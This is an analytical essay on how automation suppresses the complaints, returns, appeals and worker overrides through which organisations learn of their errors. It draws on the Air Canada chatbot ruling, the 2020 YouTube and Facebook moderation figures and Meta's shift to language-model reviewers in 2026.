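# How automation removes the complaints, returns and overrides that reveal its errors

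## What complaints, returns and overrides tell an organisation

Organisations learn about many of their mistakes from other people. A customer disputes a bill, a buyer sends back a leaking kettle, a claimant appeals against a refused benefit, or a warehouse worker ignores an instruction that makes no sense. Each is an error signal, an event that gives the organisation reason to think a decision may have been wrong. Error signals are expensive to handle, and organisations generally want fewer of them.

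Automation can reduce complaints, returns and overrides in two ways. A better system makes fewer mistakes, so people have less to complain about. But a system that replaces staff also removes people who used to spot mistakes, take complaints, open returned parcels and refuse bad instructions, so those signals disappear even if the mistakes continue. People often confuse whether an automated system makes more errors than the staff it replaced with whether anyone can still find out.

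### One refused refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight after a grandmother's death. The site's chatbot suggested that travellers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after booking, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that ended the dispute. But the policy on the airline's website did not allow claims for the fare after the trip.

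Moffatt applied less than a week after buying the ticket, and the airline refused. He kept trying by email for two and a half months, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. In February 2023 he sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot conversation. Air Canada conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still paid nothing. Business Law Today reports that the airline's representative also said it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. A year later the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, essentially the difference between the bereavement fare and the price Moffatt had paid (Thompson, 2024).

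The employees who refused the refund were applying the written policy. The mistake was in the chatbot's answer, given in a conversation that involved no employee. The conflict between the two came to light only because Moffatt had a screenshot. His complaint is one error signal, but it doesn't show how many other travellers read the same answer, paid the full fare and never complained.

### The correction channel

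The path from a mistake to its repair is the correction channel, and it has five steps:

1. An error occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. That person has a way to report it.
4. The report reaches someone who can change the system.
5. That person makes the change.

For a report to correct an error, someone must notice the error and report it, the report must reach the right staff, and they must act on it. Modest losses at each step compound quickly. If each step succeeds half the time, about 6% of errors lead to a change.

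Automation can affect every step, starting with the errors themselves. A faulty rule in a program misreads every file of the same kind, so if left uncorrected it does more damage than a tired clerk who misreads one. Errors become harder to notice because there are fewer points at which a person handles the case and might see that something is wrong. They become harder to report if the only contact left is a bot or a form with no box for the problem. A report can then reach someone who can settle the individual case but has no say over the software. The organisation may also have bought the software from a contractor, who changes it only on request.

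*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines such breaks for a real system. Caseworkers in a Dutch city use a program called Avola when they decide who qualifies for welfare benefits, but they have the final say. Avola is a rule engine, which means that programmers have turned the written law into explicit rules, and legal experts have checked the result. The researchers drew on interviews, documents and workshops with eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations, then used a method from industrial safety to identify how things could go wrong. The failures in their scenarios are possible, but nobody observed them happening.

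In the scenario for noticing, a citizen's record is out of date and Avola recommends a refusal. The caseworker approves it because he or she thinks Avola simply carries out the law. A caseworker who notices the problem can override the recommendation. Accepting a recommendation requires no written justification, but one participant pointed out that overriding it may mean writing one under time pressure, for quality-assurance staff who check whether the override was warranted.

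The citizen can complain. The municipality sorts complaints by department and sends each one to the caseworker responsible for the case. The caseworker may well correct the individual decision, but does not maintain the rules. De Troya and colleagues note that unless somebody adds up the complaints, the pattern stays hidden, nobody files a change request and the developer leaves the fault in place. In its own assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights, the city recorded that nobody tracked error metrics. It answered a question about which metrics it used by saying that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". That may be true, but the city had little basis for saying so because it did not count its errors. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the document, and they attributed its thin answers to a probable shortage of expertise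 or resources.

An organisation can compensate a person without correcting its system, or correct the system without compensating the person. In the Air Canada case, Moffatt's report apparently reached someone who could get the chatbot changed, but Moffatt got no money. In the Dutch scenario, the citizen could win the benefit while the rule that caused the refusal still led to refusals for other people.

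### How the signals differ

Complaints, returns, appeals and overrides all help an organisation correct its errors, but they differ in when they arrive, who they come from and how much information they contain.

| Signal | Speed | Coverage | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override by a worker | Usually before the decision takes effect | Cases a worker handles, and errors visible from that worker's position | Good if the worker records a reason, otherwise only the fact of disagreement |
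| Complaint by the affected person | Days to months afterwards | People who notice the error and think complaining worth the trouble | An account in the person's own words, sometimes with evidence, though the person may misjudge the cause |
| Return of a product | After delivery and often after some use | Physical goods, and buyers who bother to send them back | The faulty object itself, provided someone inspects it |
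| Appeal against a decision | Often slow, since a formal review takes time | Decisions that carry a right of appeal, almost always ones that went against the person | A second judgment on one case, often with reasons |

Overrides are the fastest of the three signals, because a worker who overrides a decision catches the error and prevents the harm in the same act. An organisation can also easily lose them without noticing. When it removes a checking step, it can see the wages it saves, but it may have no record of the mistakes the step used to stop if workers fixed them without reporting them.

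A complaint, return, override or appeal does not prove that an error occurred. Workers sometimes override a sound recommendation, and buyers return shoes because they ordered two sizes. Appeals come closest to a verdict, so people can easily read too much into them. If reviewers look at 100 appeals from a batch of 10,000 decisions and reverse 40, the overturn rate is 40%. That rate cannot be applied to the other 9,900 decisions, because people tend to appeal when they have both the energy and a case they think they can win. It also leaves out mistakes in people's favour, since hardly anyone appeals against a refund that the company should have refused.

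The number of complaints an organisation records depends on what it counts as a complaint. Under an older code from the Housing Ombudsman, which deals with disputes between tenants and social landlords in England, a landlord could avoid logging a complaint from a dissatisfied tenant if the two agreed on another approach. The Housing Ombudsman's *FAQs on the Complaint Handling Code* explains that the new code removes this option so that landlords record complaints, and report their volumes, consistently. A landlord that had often used the option could expect its complaint figures to rise under the new code even if the condition of its housing had not changed.

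### Exit and voice

If Moffatt had sent no emails and had booked the next trip with another airline, Air Canada would have lost a customer without knowing why. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory around the difference between leaving and complaining in a 1970 book about how firms, organisations and states respond to decline. His later encyclopedia entry, *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), defines exit as withdrawal from a relationship and voice as an attempt to improve it through communication.

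Exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) can both alert managers that something is wrong. Hirschman regarded exit as powerful but blunt, because a fall in sales prompts managers to look for causes, but the customers who left have no interest in helping them. A complaint explains at least part of what went wrong. The screenshot in the Air Canada case identified the exact faulty answer, which no sales figure could have done. Hirschman also argued that employees' complaints through a trade union give managers more information than a string of resignations. Workers who override a system are also using voice, as part of their job.

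Voice takes time and effort, which for a single customer with a small loss will often outweigh anything a complaint could win. Moffatt spent months on emails, then brought a legal claim and won $650.88 in damages. Making it slightly harder to complain can therefore silence many people. Some of them leave, while others stay and put up with the problem. Hirschman thought that situations with little exit and little voice had been more common in history than situations with plenty of both. A company can easily mistake this silence for contentment. If it judges its customer service by the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent, it counts customers who gave up the same way as customers who got an answer.

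Exit can also weaken voice. In Hirschman's example, when public schools begin to decline, the parents who move their children to private schools may be the same ones who would otherwise have pressed for reform, and the public schools get worse without them. Similarly, if a company's most demanding customers leave early, its complaints could fall while its service gets worse.

When people have nowhere else to go, an organisation cannot learn of its errors from their leaving. A person who depends on a welfare benefit, for example, cannot take the claim to a competing agency. Complaints and appeals are then the main signals from outside, and an agency that makes them difficult has few other ways to discover its errors.

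### Selective observation

Silence matters more because the errors that come to light are seldom a fair sample of all errors. An organisation usually learns the true outcome in only some cases, and which ones depends on either its own decision or people's willingness to complain. This selective observation has a precise form in learning theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how many mistakes a learner must make before it gets a rule right.

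*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) describes a learner who finds out the right answer only after accepting an item. In the version in *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023), apples arrive one at a time and the learner tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but a discarded apple gives no feedback, so the learner never discovers that it was good. Raman and colleagues compare this to a spam filter. People see the junk that reaches the inbox, but often never check the spam folder.

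A small example shows how many more mistakes a learner can make when feedback is missing. Suppose there are 10,000 apples of many varieties, and exactly one variety is rotten. A learner who starts by tasting everything bites into the rotten variety once and then avoids it, making one mistake in total. If instead exactly one variety is good, a learner who discards everything throws that variety away every time it turns up and never finds out that it is good.

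The remedy is to taste some apples at random. If the learner tastes each apple with probability *p* until it finds the good variety, it will bite into at most about 10,000 × *p* rotten apples and, on average, throw away fewer than 1/*p* good ones before tasting one. The total is smallest when *p* is 1 in 100, which gives roughly 100 bad bites and 100 wasted apples, or 200 mistakes at worst. A learner who was told whether each apple was good, tasted or not, would have needed only one mistake to find the good variety.

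With *T* apples in place of 10,000, the same sum comes to 2√*T*. Raman and colleagues prove that this square-root growth is typical of the problem. When some perfect rule exists and the learner gets full feedback, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to *T*. One-sided feedback adds a class of problems in between, where mistakes grow with √*T*. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that wherever a perfect rule exists and a randomised learner can succeed, a learner that makes no random choices can too. That learner still has to taste apples, because nothing else produces feedback.

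Refund decisions resemble apple tasting, in which a discarded apple provides no feedback, except that a refused customer can object. Complaints and appeals therefore give a company some feedback on its refusals. If the company closes off complaints, it will get no such feedback unless it deliberately grants some refunds that its software would refuse.

A related difficulty arises when an organisation wants to measure a system before putting it in charge. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. The recorded outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, therefore exist only for defendants whom judges chose to release, and they are not a random sample.

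D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the same obstacle as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. Loan officers had made all the past decisions, so the company had repayment records only for the loans they approved. D'Amour could use those records to check an AI system's judgment where it would have rejected a loan the officers approved, but not where it would have approved a loan they rejected.

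In an invented example, officers approve 60 of 100 loan applicants and refuse 40. The AI system would approve 70, including 50 whom the officers approved and 20 whom they refused. The company knows that 3 of the 50 defaulted. The other 20 never got loans and might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the system's default rate could be anything from 3 in 70 to 23 in 70, or about 4% to 33%. The company cannot safely assume that the 20 would have behaved like similar applicants who got loans. D'Amour's commentary stresses that officers may have refused them because of something they saw in the interview and never wrote down.

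D'Amour also explains a method, developed by Ben-Michael and colleagues, for narrowing the range. The lender randomly assigns applicants to two groups of officers. The groups follow different rules, or only one of them gets AI advice. Each group approves some people the other might have refused, so the lender sees outcomes it would otherwise have missed. This narrows the range but does not eliminate it. The method requires at least two ways of deciding to be in use at once, so a lender that replaces all its officers with one system can no longer use it.

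### When errors halve and signals vanish

A hypothetical organisation makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, first with staff checking the results and later with an automated system working alone. For simplicity, every override and complaint in this example concerns a real error.

| | With staff | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors | 20,000 (2%) | 10,000 (1%) |
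| Errors that staff override | 6,000 (30%) | 0 |
| Errors that reach people | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| Complaints about those errors | 1,400 (10%) | 200 (2%) |
| Total error signals | 7,400 | 200 |

Errors halve, while recorded errors fall by 97%. A manager who looked only at recorded errors would think the new system much better than it is. The number of errors that reach the public falls by only 29%, from 14,000 to 10,000, because staff used to stop 6,000 errors before they did any harm.

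The bottom row would show nearly as large a fall in signals even if automation had increased errors. If the error rate were 4% instead of 1%, there would be 40,000 errors and, at the same rate of complaint, 800 signals, which is still a fall of 89%. The count would return to 7,400 only if the system got 37% of its decisions wrong.

The number of signals equals the number of decisions, times the share that are wrong, times the share of errors that somebody reports. Before automation, staff overrides and complaints together picked up 37% of errors. Afterwards, complaints alone pick up 2%. An organisation that sees 200 signals knows how many decisions it made, but not what share were wrong or what share of the errors were reported. If 37% of errors were still picked up, 200 signals would mean about 540 errors. If only 1% were, they would mean 20,000, as many as before automation.

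In practice, people also complain about some correct decisions. If one in every thousand correct decisions drew a complaint after automation, that would add 990 mistaken complaints to the 200 genuine ones. Staff who found that five complaints in six had no basis might reasonably start to distrust them all.

A fall in complaints can mean that service has improved or that the complaints process is picking up a smaller share of errors, and an organisation cannot tell which from the count alone. A rise is also ambiguous, because a company that makes complaining easier will hear about more errors even if it makes no more than before. To tell these explanations apart, an organisation needs an estimate of its errors that does not depend on people choosing to report them, such as a random audit, in which reviewers carefully check a random sample of cases.

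## YouTube and Facebook without their reviewers in 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent home the people who decided whether videos and posts broke their rules, and gave much of the work to software. This made the pandemic a natural experiment, an unplanned event that changes conditions much as an experimenter might. YouTube kept appeals open and assigned extra staff to them, while Facebook often could not offer users an appeal.

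Both companies expected more mistakes. YouTube warned in March that its software might remove some videos that broke no rules, and that appeals would take longer. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "we may be a little less effective in the near term", according to Michigan Public (2020).

### What reviewers did for the software

Both companies use classifiers, programs that estimate how likely content is to break a rule. Normally, a classifier flags a video and a reviewer decides whether it stays up, as YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. Each time they clear one, they override the classifier, which prevents a wrongful removal and provides an example of a false alarm for training the classifier.

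Facebook's reviewers did the same two jobs. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, vice president of integrity, told journalists in August that software uses each reviewer's decision to find similar or identical posts. One human decision could therefore remove many copies. Reviewers also mark which rule a post breaks. The company, by then renamed Meta, called this feedback loop "vital" in *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022).

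A classifier that has seen few examples of something tends to get it wrong. Facebook's software removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms after misclassifying it as forbidden nudity. Facebook told the Oversight Board, an outside panel that rules on some of the company's moderation decisions, that posts about breast cancer were very rare compared with nudity that broke the rules, so the software had few examples to learn from. The company also could not exempt every post that mentioned breast cancer, because some people used the phrase to get past the filter.

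Sending reviewers home therefore left many of the classifiers' decisions unchecked right away. It also gave the classifiers fewer new examples to learn from, which had a slower effect.

### YouTube's wider net

YouTube let software remove more videos without review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. It could have limited removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Those removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

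The company also tried to limit the damage to video creators. It stopped issuing strikes (penalties against an account) for videos that software had removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It prepared for more appeals as well.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
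| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The counts of appeals and reinstatements come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Reports differ on how many videos YouTube removed in the first quarter. YouTube announced that it removed more than twice as many in the second quarter, which would put the first-quarter total below 5.7 million. But Tubefilter (2020) and the marketing publication WARC both give 6.1 million, which makes the increase 87%.

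The first quarter of 2020 was also a low baseline. WARC noted that removals were about two million below normal and had been equally low at the end of 2019, before the pandemic. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019. The 11,401,696 removals in spring 2020 were a record, but only 27% higher than that.

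The share of removals that people appealed hardly changed, even though the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. A manager who tracked only the appeal rate would have seen almost no sign of trouble. People can also file many appeals when few succeed. In another quarter covered by Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube received 369,398 appeals, more than in spring 2020, but reinstated only 46,372 videos, or 13%.

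### How many of YouTube's removals were wrong

If reviewers were right to restore about 160,000 of 11.4 million removed videos, at least 1.4% of removals were wrong. This minimum is slightly imprecise because Google counts a reinstatement in the quarter when it happens, and the video may have been removed in the previous quarter.

The 50% overturn rate covers only removals that were appealed, and owners of harmless videos probably appeal more often than owners of videos that broke the rules. Applying that rate to all removals would give 5.7 million mistakes, which is therefore probably too high.

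The error rate among all removals depends on the size of that difference. About half of the appealed removals were wrongful. If owners of wrongly removed videos were *k* times as likely to appeal as owners of rightly removed ones, there would be one mistake for every *k* correct decisions among all removals, an error rate of 1/(*k* + 1).

| Owners of wrongly removed videos were | Share of removals that were wrong | Wrongful removals |
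|---|---|---|
| equally likely to appeal | 50% | 5.7 million |
| 5 times as likely | 17% | 1.9 million |
| 10 times as likely | 9% | 1.0 million |
| 20 times as likely | 5% | 0.5 million |
| about 70 times as likely, so that every one of them appealed | 1.4% | 0.16 million |

YouTube's figures do not reveal *k*. A random audit of removals would have supplied the error rate directly.

The figures are better evidence of how much the error rate changed than of how high it was. In the first quarter reviewers reversed one decision for every three they upheld, and in the second they reversed as many as they upheld. If *k* stayed the same, the ratio of wrong removals to right ones tripled. With a *k* of 10, for instance, the error rate would have risen from about 3% to 9%.

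But *k* may well have changed. Someone facing a strike has a reason to appeal even with a weak case, and YouTube was now issuing fewer strikes. If that discouraged weak appeals, the overturn rate would have risen without any fall in accuracy. The mix of removed videos also changed. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason for removal, according to MyJoyOnline. At the end of 2019, 65% of removed videos first flagged by software had no views, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. In spring 2020, about 42% of all removed videos had no views, as Axios reported in *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. Software had first flagged 95% of all the videos removed that spring, so the two figures are roughly comparable. People probably try harder to get a video restored if it has an audience.

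The figures also don't compare software with people on equal terms. YouTube set its software to act on weaker suspicion, and any classifier removes more harmless videos under a looser setting. The published totals do not separate the extra mistakes caused by that choice from those caused by the absence of reviewers. Still, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times in September that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that the company was bringing back more reviewers, Tubefilter reported.

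### Facebook's missing appeals

Even this much arithmetic is impossible with Facebook's figures, because so few people could appeal. Instead, users could register disagreement. The company told them that "we likely won't review content a second time", according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. Rosen said on the August call that staff looked at these responses in aggregate for possible problems and restored posts where appropriate.

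Appeals against Facebook's hate speech decisions, which can reveal errors, almost disappeared in the second quarter of 2020. Facebook acted on 9.6 million hate speech posts in the first quarter and 22.5 million in the second. Meanwhile, appeals fell from 1.2 million to 29,900, according to ADL's *Facebook's Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020), an analysis by an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. Users appealed about one decision in eight in the first quarter and about one in 750 in the second. The comparison is rough because some appeals arrive in the quarter after the removal, as Meta notes in *Appealed content* (2022).

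On Instagram, which Facebook owns, the number of appeals fell to zero. The digital rights group EFF pointed to the effect on posts removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation. In the first quarter, Instagram removed about a million of these posts and restored 16,200 after appeals. In the second quarter, it removed about 480,000 and restored 10. At the first quarter's rate, it would have restored about 7,800. Instagram's software is unlikely to have improved that much just as the company closed appeals, so most of the difference is probably mistakes that nobody corrected.

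Facebook could still correct some errors without appeals. In the second quarter it restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, about 6% of the 8.7 million it acted on. Instagram restored only 70 such posts, and EFF argued that the gap showed the value of appeals. The argument is weak, because Gizmodo found no sign that Facebook had processed any appeals in that category either. The software copies decisions, so if it has matched thousands of posts to one wrongly labelled example, correcting that example can restore them all. This explanation is likelier but still a guess, because Facebook did not explain the restorations.

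Aggregate feedback works well for mistakes of that kind, because many people object to the same thing, but it is much less useful for a single misjudged post. In November 2020 a Facebook user in India shared a 17-minute interview from a Punjabi-language news outlet, with a comment accusing a Hindu nationalist organisation of threatening Sikhs. One person reported the post for terrorism, and a reviewer took it down, which automatically restricted the user's account. Facebook said it could not hear an appeal because the pandemic had reduced its capacity.

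The user appealed to the Oversight Board. After the board selected the case, Facebook reviewed the post again, found that it mentioned nobody on its list of dangerous groups and restored it. In its decision on *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India*, the board wrote that Facebook probably would not have restored the post if the board had not identified the case. A person made the original mistake, so better software would not necessarily have prevented the harm, but an ordinary appeal might have ended it much sooner.

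The board asked Facebook to restore human review and appeals to their earlier levels. In May 2021, more than a year after the first lockdowns, Facebook was still working on this, according to Meta's *Case on Punjabi concern over the RSS in India* (2023).

### Counting removals without knowing what remained

Appeals concern posts that a company has taken down. To find out what it has missed, Facebook estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content. Producing this estimate requires staff but not complaints. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), Facebook gave no second-quarter prevalence figures for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity and sexual activity, and blamed reduced review capacity. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that the company had prioritized removing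 harmful content over measuring it.

The lack of prevalence estimates mattered most for violent content. Facebook acted on 25.4 million violent or graphic posts in the first quarter of 2020 and 15.1 million in the second. Without prevalence estimates, nobody could tell whether users had posted less of this content or Facebook had missed more of it.

Facebook did explain why the number of suicide and self-injury posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second. On Instagram, the number fell from 1.3 million to 275,000. Rosen said that reviewers could not look at such graphic material at home, with other people around them. The software also relied on reviewers' decisions to find copies of a post, so each missing decision could leave many posts online.

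The absence of reviewers explains at most part of the decline on Facebook. Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the drop came before the second quarter of 2020, and reviewers were at work for most of the first quarter. Instagram's figures fit the explanation better. They returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*) and reached 3.4 million in the fourth as more reviewers came back.

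Hate speech removals, however, rose because Facebook had been automating them. In the first half of 2020 it extended or improved its software in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. The software found 89% of the hate speech posts Facebook acted on in the first quarter before any user reported them, and about 95% in the second. That works out at 8.5 million posts in the first quarter and about 21 million in the second, while the number that users reported first stayed at a little over 1 million.

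It is less clear what the software was finding. On the August call, a French journalist asked whether there was simply more hate speech, with everyone at home and online. Rosen repeated that automation had driven the rise, but said the company was still working on a measure of how much hate speech people saw. The first estimate, for July to September, was 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. Without an earlier figure for comparison, it could not show whether the extra removals had reduced how much hate speech people saw. Because there were very few appeals, there was also little evidence of how many of the removed posts had been hate speech.

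### The slower effect on the software

In February 2021 Varun Reddy, a content policy manager at Facebook, acknowledged that the loss of reviewers had also affected the classifiers. He said that having fewer human checks had changed "how effective the AI is over time", according to Quartz (2021), and hoped that the systems would return to full strength in the coming weeks and months. Facebook did not say how large the effect was. But the company had an interest in praising its software, which makes the admission more credible, and Rosen had said six months earlier that the software needed a continuing supply of reviewers' decisions.

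Automation can remove much of the feedback YouTube gets from its reviewers, who normally catch millions of false alarms each quarter. When software removes a video on its own, the company learns of a false alarm only if the owner appeals. In spring 2020, successful appeals revealed about 161,000 false alarms. The reviewers still at work must have caught others, but YouTube did not give a number in its announcement. Although appeals were open and well staffed, they could not have replaced the examples that routine review used to provide.

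King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, announced that Facebook would from then on use automation first for all types of violation, as it already did for spam. Reviewers would see fewer minor reports and spend more time on appeals and on training and measuring the software. Facebook had struggled to staff both of these jobs that spring. Years later, Meta began replacing reviewers with language models.

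## Meta's replacement of reviewers with language models since 2026

Facebook treated the loss of its reviewers in 2020 as an emergency, but in 2026 its parent company, Meta, began to replace reviewers deliberately. On 19 March Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would move content enforcement on its apps to more advanced AI systems and rely less on the outside contractors that supply reviewers. It promised to deploy these systems only once they consistently outperformed its current methods. It said people would still "play a key role" in the most serious decisions, and its first example was appeals against disabled accounts.

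Meta also launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. The assistant can reset passwords, take scam reports, and explain why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. Meta was therefore automating much of its complaint handling as well as the decisions that people complain about. It had announced tests of the assistant in December 2025 in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, where it also said that AI was helping it avoid disabling accounts by mistake, but gave no figures for this.

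In the March announcement, Meta reported that AI had found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams in early tests, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said the new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages previously. Other results in the announcement depended on what users told the company. Reports about impostors posing as the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%, probably because there were fewer impostors, though the drop in reports alone cannot establish that. Most people who gave feedback on the support assistant were positive, but this is weaker evidence because people who gave up on the assistant may not have rated it.

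### Fewer staff and more automated reviews

That spring Meta cut 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 jobs, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The cuts included people on the integrity teams, which deal with abuse such as hate speech and disinformation, according to the digital rights network APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The 8,000 jobs were from across the company and exclude contractors, so they don't show how many reviewers were lost. Meta had considered cutting some teams by up to 60%. It cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents, programs meant to carry out tasks on their own, achieved less than it had hoped, according to Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*.

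By June, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). The same source said Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), an earlier article based on the same newspaper's reporting, applied the 90% to reviews of posts and ads in general. Under Wallace's narrower version, people would keep a larger share of the work in the other categories.

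*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change had been "a mess". Some teams had two-thirds or half of their former staff. One employee repeatedly tried to reach particular teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Staff also said that the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rules. Users then had more trouble than before getting these mistakes fixed.

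These accounts come from unnamed people who may resent the cuts, and a few bad cases don't show the error rate of a system that handles billions of posts. But employees are likely to know whether a team still exists. When a team is gone, people may still notice and report errors, but their reports reach nobody who can change the system.

### One ban and one appeal

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, and their Facebook and Instagram accounts had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. The New York Times reported the case in July, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarised it.

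Meta never identified the offending post, according to *Instagram*, a Notebookcheck article about the bans. Hanson appealed, but she had little to argue against because she didn't know which post it was. A week later Meta refused the appeal and told her that it would permanently delete all her information, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

If the ban was a mistake, as Constantin describes it, refusing the appeal also hid the mistake from Meta. A wrongly refused appeal lowers a company's overturn rate, and Meta's statistics would count the Hansons' ban as a decision that the company had checked and found correct.

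Constantin calls the appeal automated. Meta had said the same month that people would keep a key role in appeals of this kind. Both accounts may be true, because people can have a key role without reading every appeal. Users cannot easily find out whether a person read theirs. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users what part automation played in reviewing their accounts.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible comments on its first case about a disabled account, which it decided in June. Most came from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong, according to the board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others said they could not appeal, or that no person seemed to have looked at their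 appeal. By July more than 60,000 users had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

Those numbers cannot show how often Meta disables accounts by mistake. The company disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for good reason, according to the board member Michael McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. If it disabled one billion accounts, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100,000 accounts wrongly disabled. A petition with 60,000 signatures is therefore consistent with a very low error rate, or with a high one if most people with a grievance never heard of it.

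### Who managed to get through

For 17 years, Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, which commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Hackers took over her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, and complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. According to Constantin, nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. An influencer also got an account back, lost it days later over copyright, then got it back again.

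Complaining through personal contacts at Meta has also worked. In the board's June case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed the matter to internal specialists. They first removed only a post that insulted her. They identified the two threats after her contacts raised the matter again, and Meta then disabled the account. The board agreed with that decision but criticised Meta for failing to review the threats quickly.

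This happened in 2025, before the new programme, so language models did not create the dependence on personal contacts. Meta had also left up posts that it should have removed, the opposite of the mistake in Rodney's case. Contacts may now be less useful. An employee told the Guardian that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anybody who can help, especially with a complicated case.

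Meta Verified, a paid subscription, includes 24-hour access to a support agent by email or chat. Some people who had lost an account opened a new one to subscribe, but told the board that they still got no meaningful help. In some cases Meta disabled the new account too, because its rules forbid banned users from opening another.

The Oversight Board cannot take users' complaints about disabled accounts. It heard the June case because Meta referred it. Meta also referred the case that the board announced on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Two users had reported an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of a Romanian fascist movement. A human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules, and the account holder did not appeal. Neither referral began with a user who said a ban was a mistake, so the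 board has examined Meta's approach to bans through cases Meta chose.

The routes that worked therefore favour people with a newsworthy story or contacts who can intervene. Someone with 200 followers who has lost their family photographs usually has neither. Users in the European Union can take a dispute to an outside body, but that option doesn't exist everywhere.

Meta could make it easier for people to recover accounts, but thieves can exploit the same help. In May hackers used the AI support assistant to break into other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson put the number at about 20,000 in June, and Constantin later put it at 34,000. Stricter identity checks would stop some thefts, but they would also block some owners in Rodney's position, who have to convince the company that someone else broke the rules.

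### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta denies that AI does worse than people. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said in July that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts the New York Times had asked about. In November Meta gave the Guardian the same two percentages. It described them as averages from its "latest tests" of enforcement against violating content, and said users could appeal if they thought it had made a mistake.

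If the figures are right, the models are a real improvement on human reviewers. They would make 870 mistakes for every 1,000 that reviewers made on the same cases, and find 1,100 violations for every 1,000 that reviewers found. A filter that flags more content normally catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, so improving both at once is harder than improving either. Automation also spares people repetitive work with graphic material, which Meta gave as one of its reasons in March.

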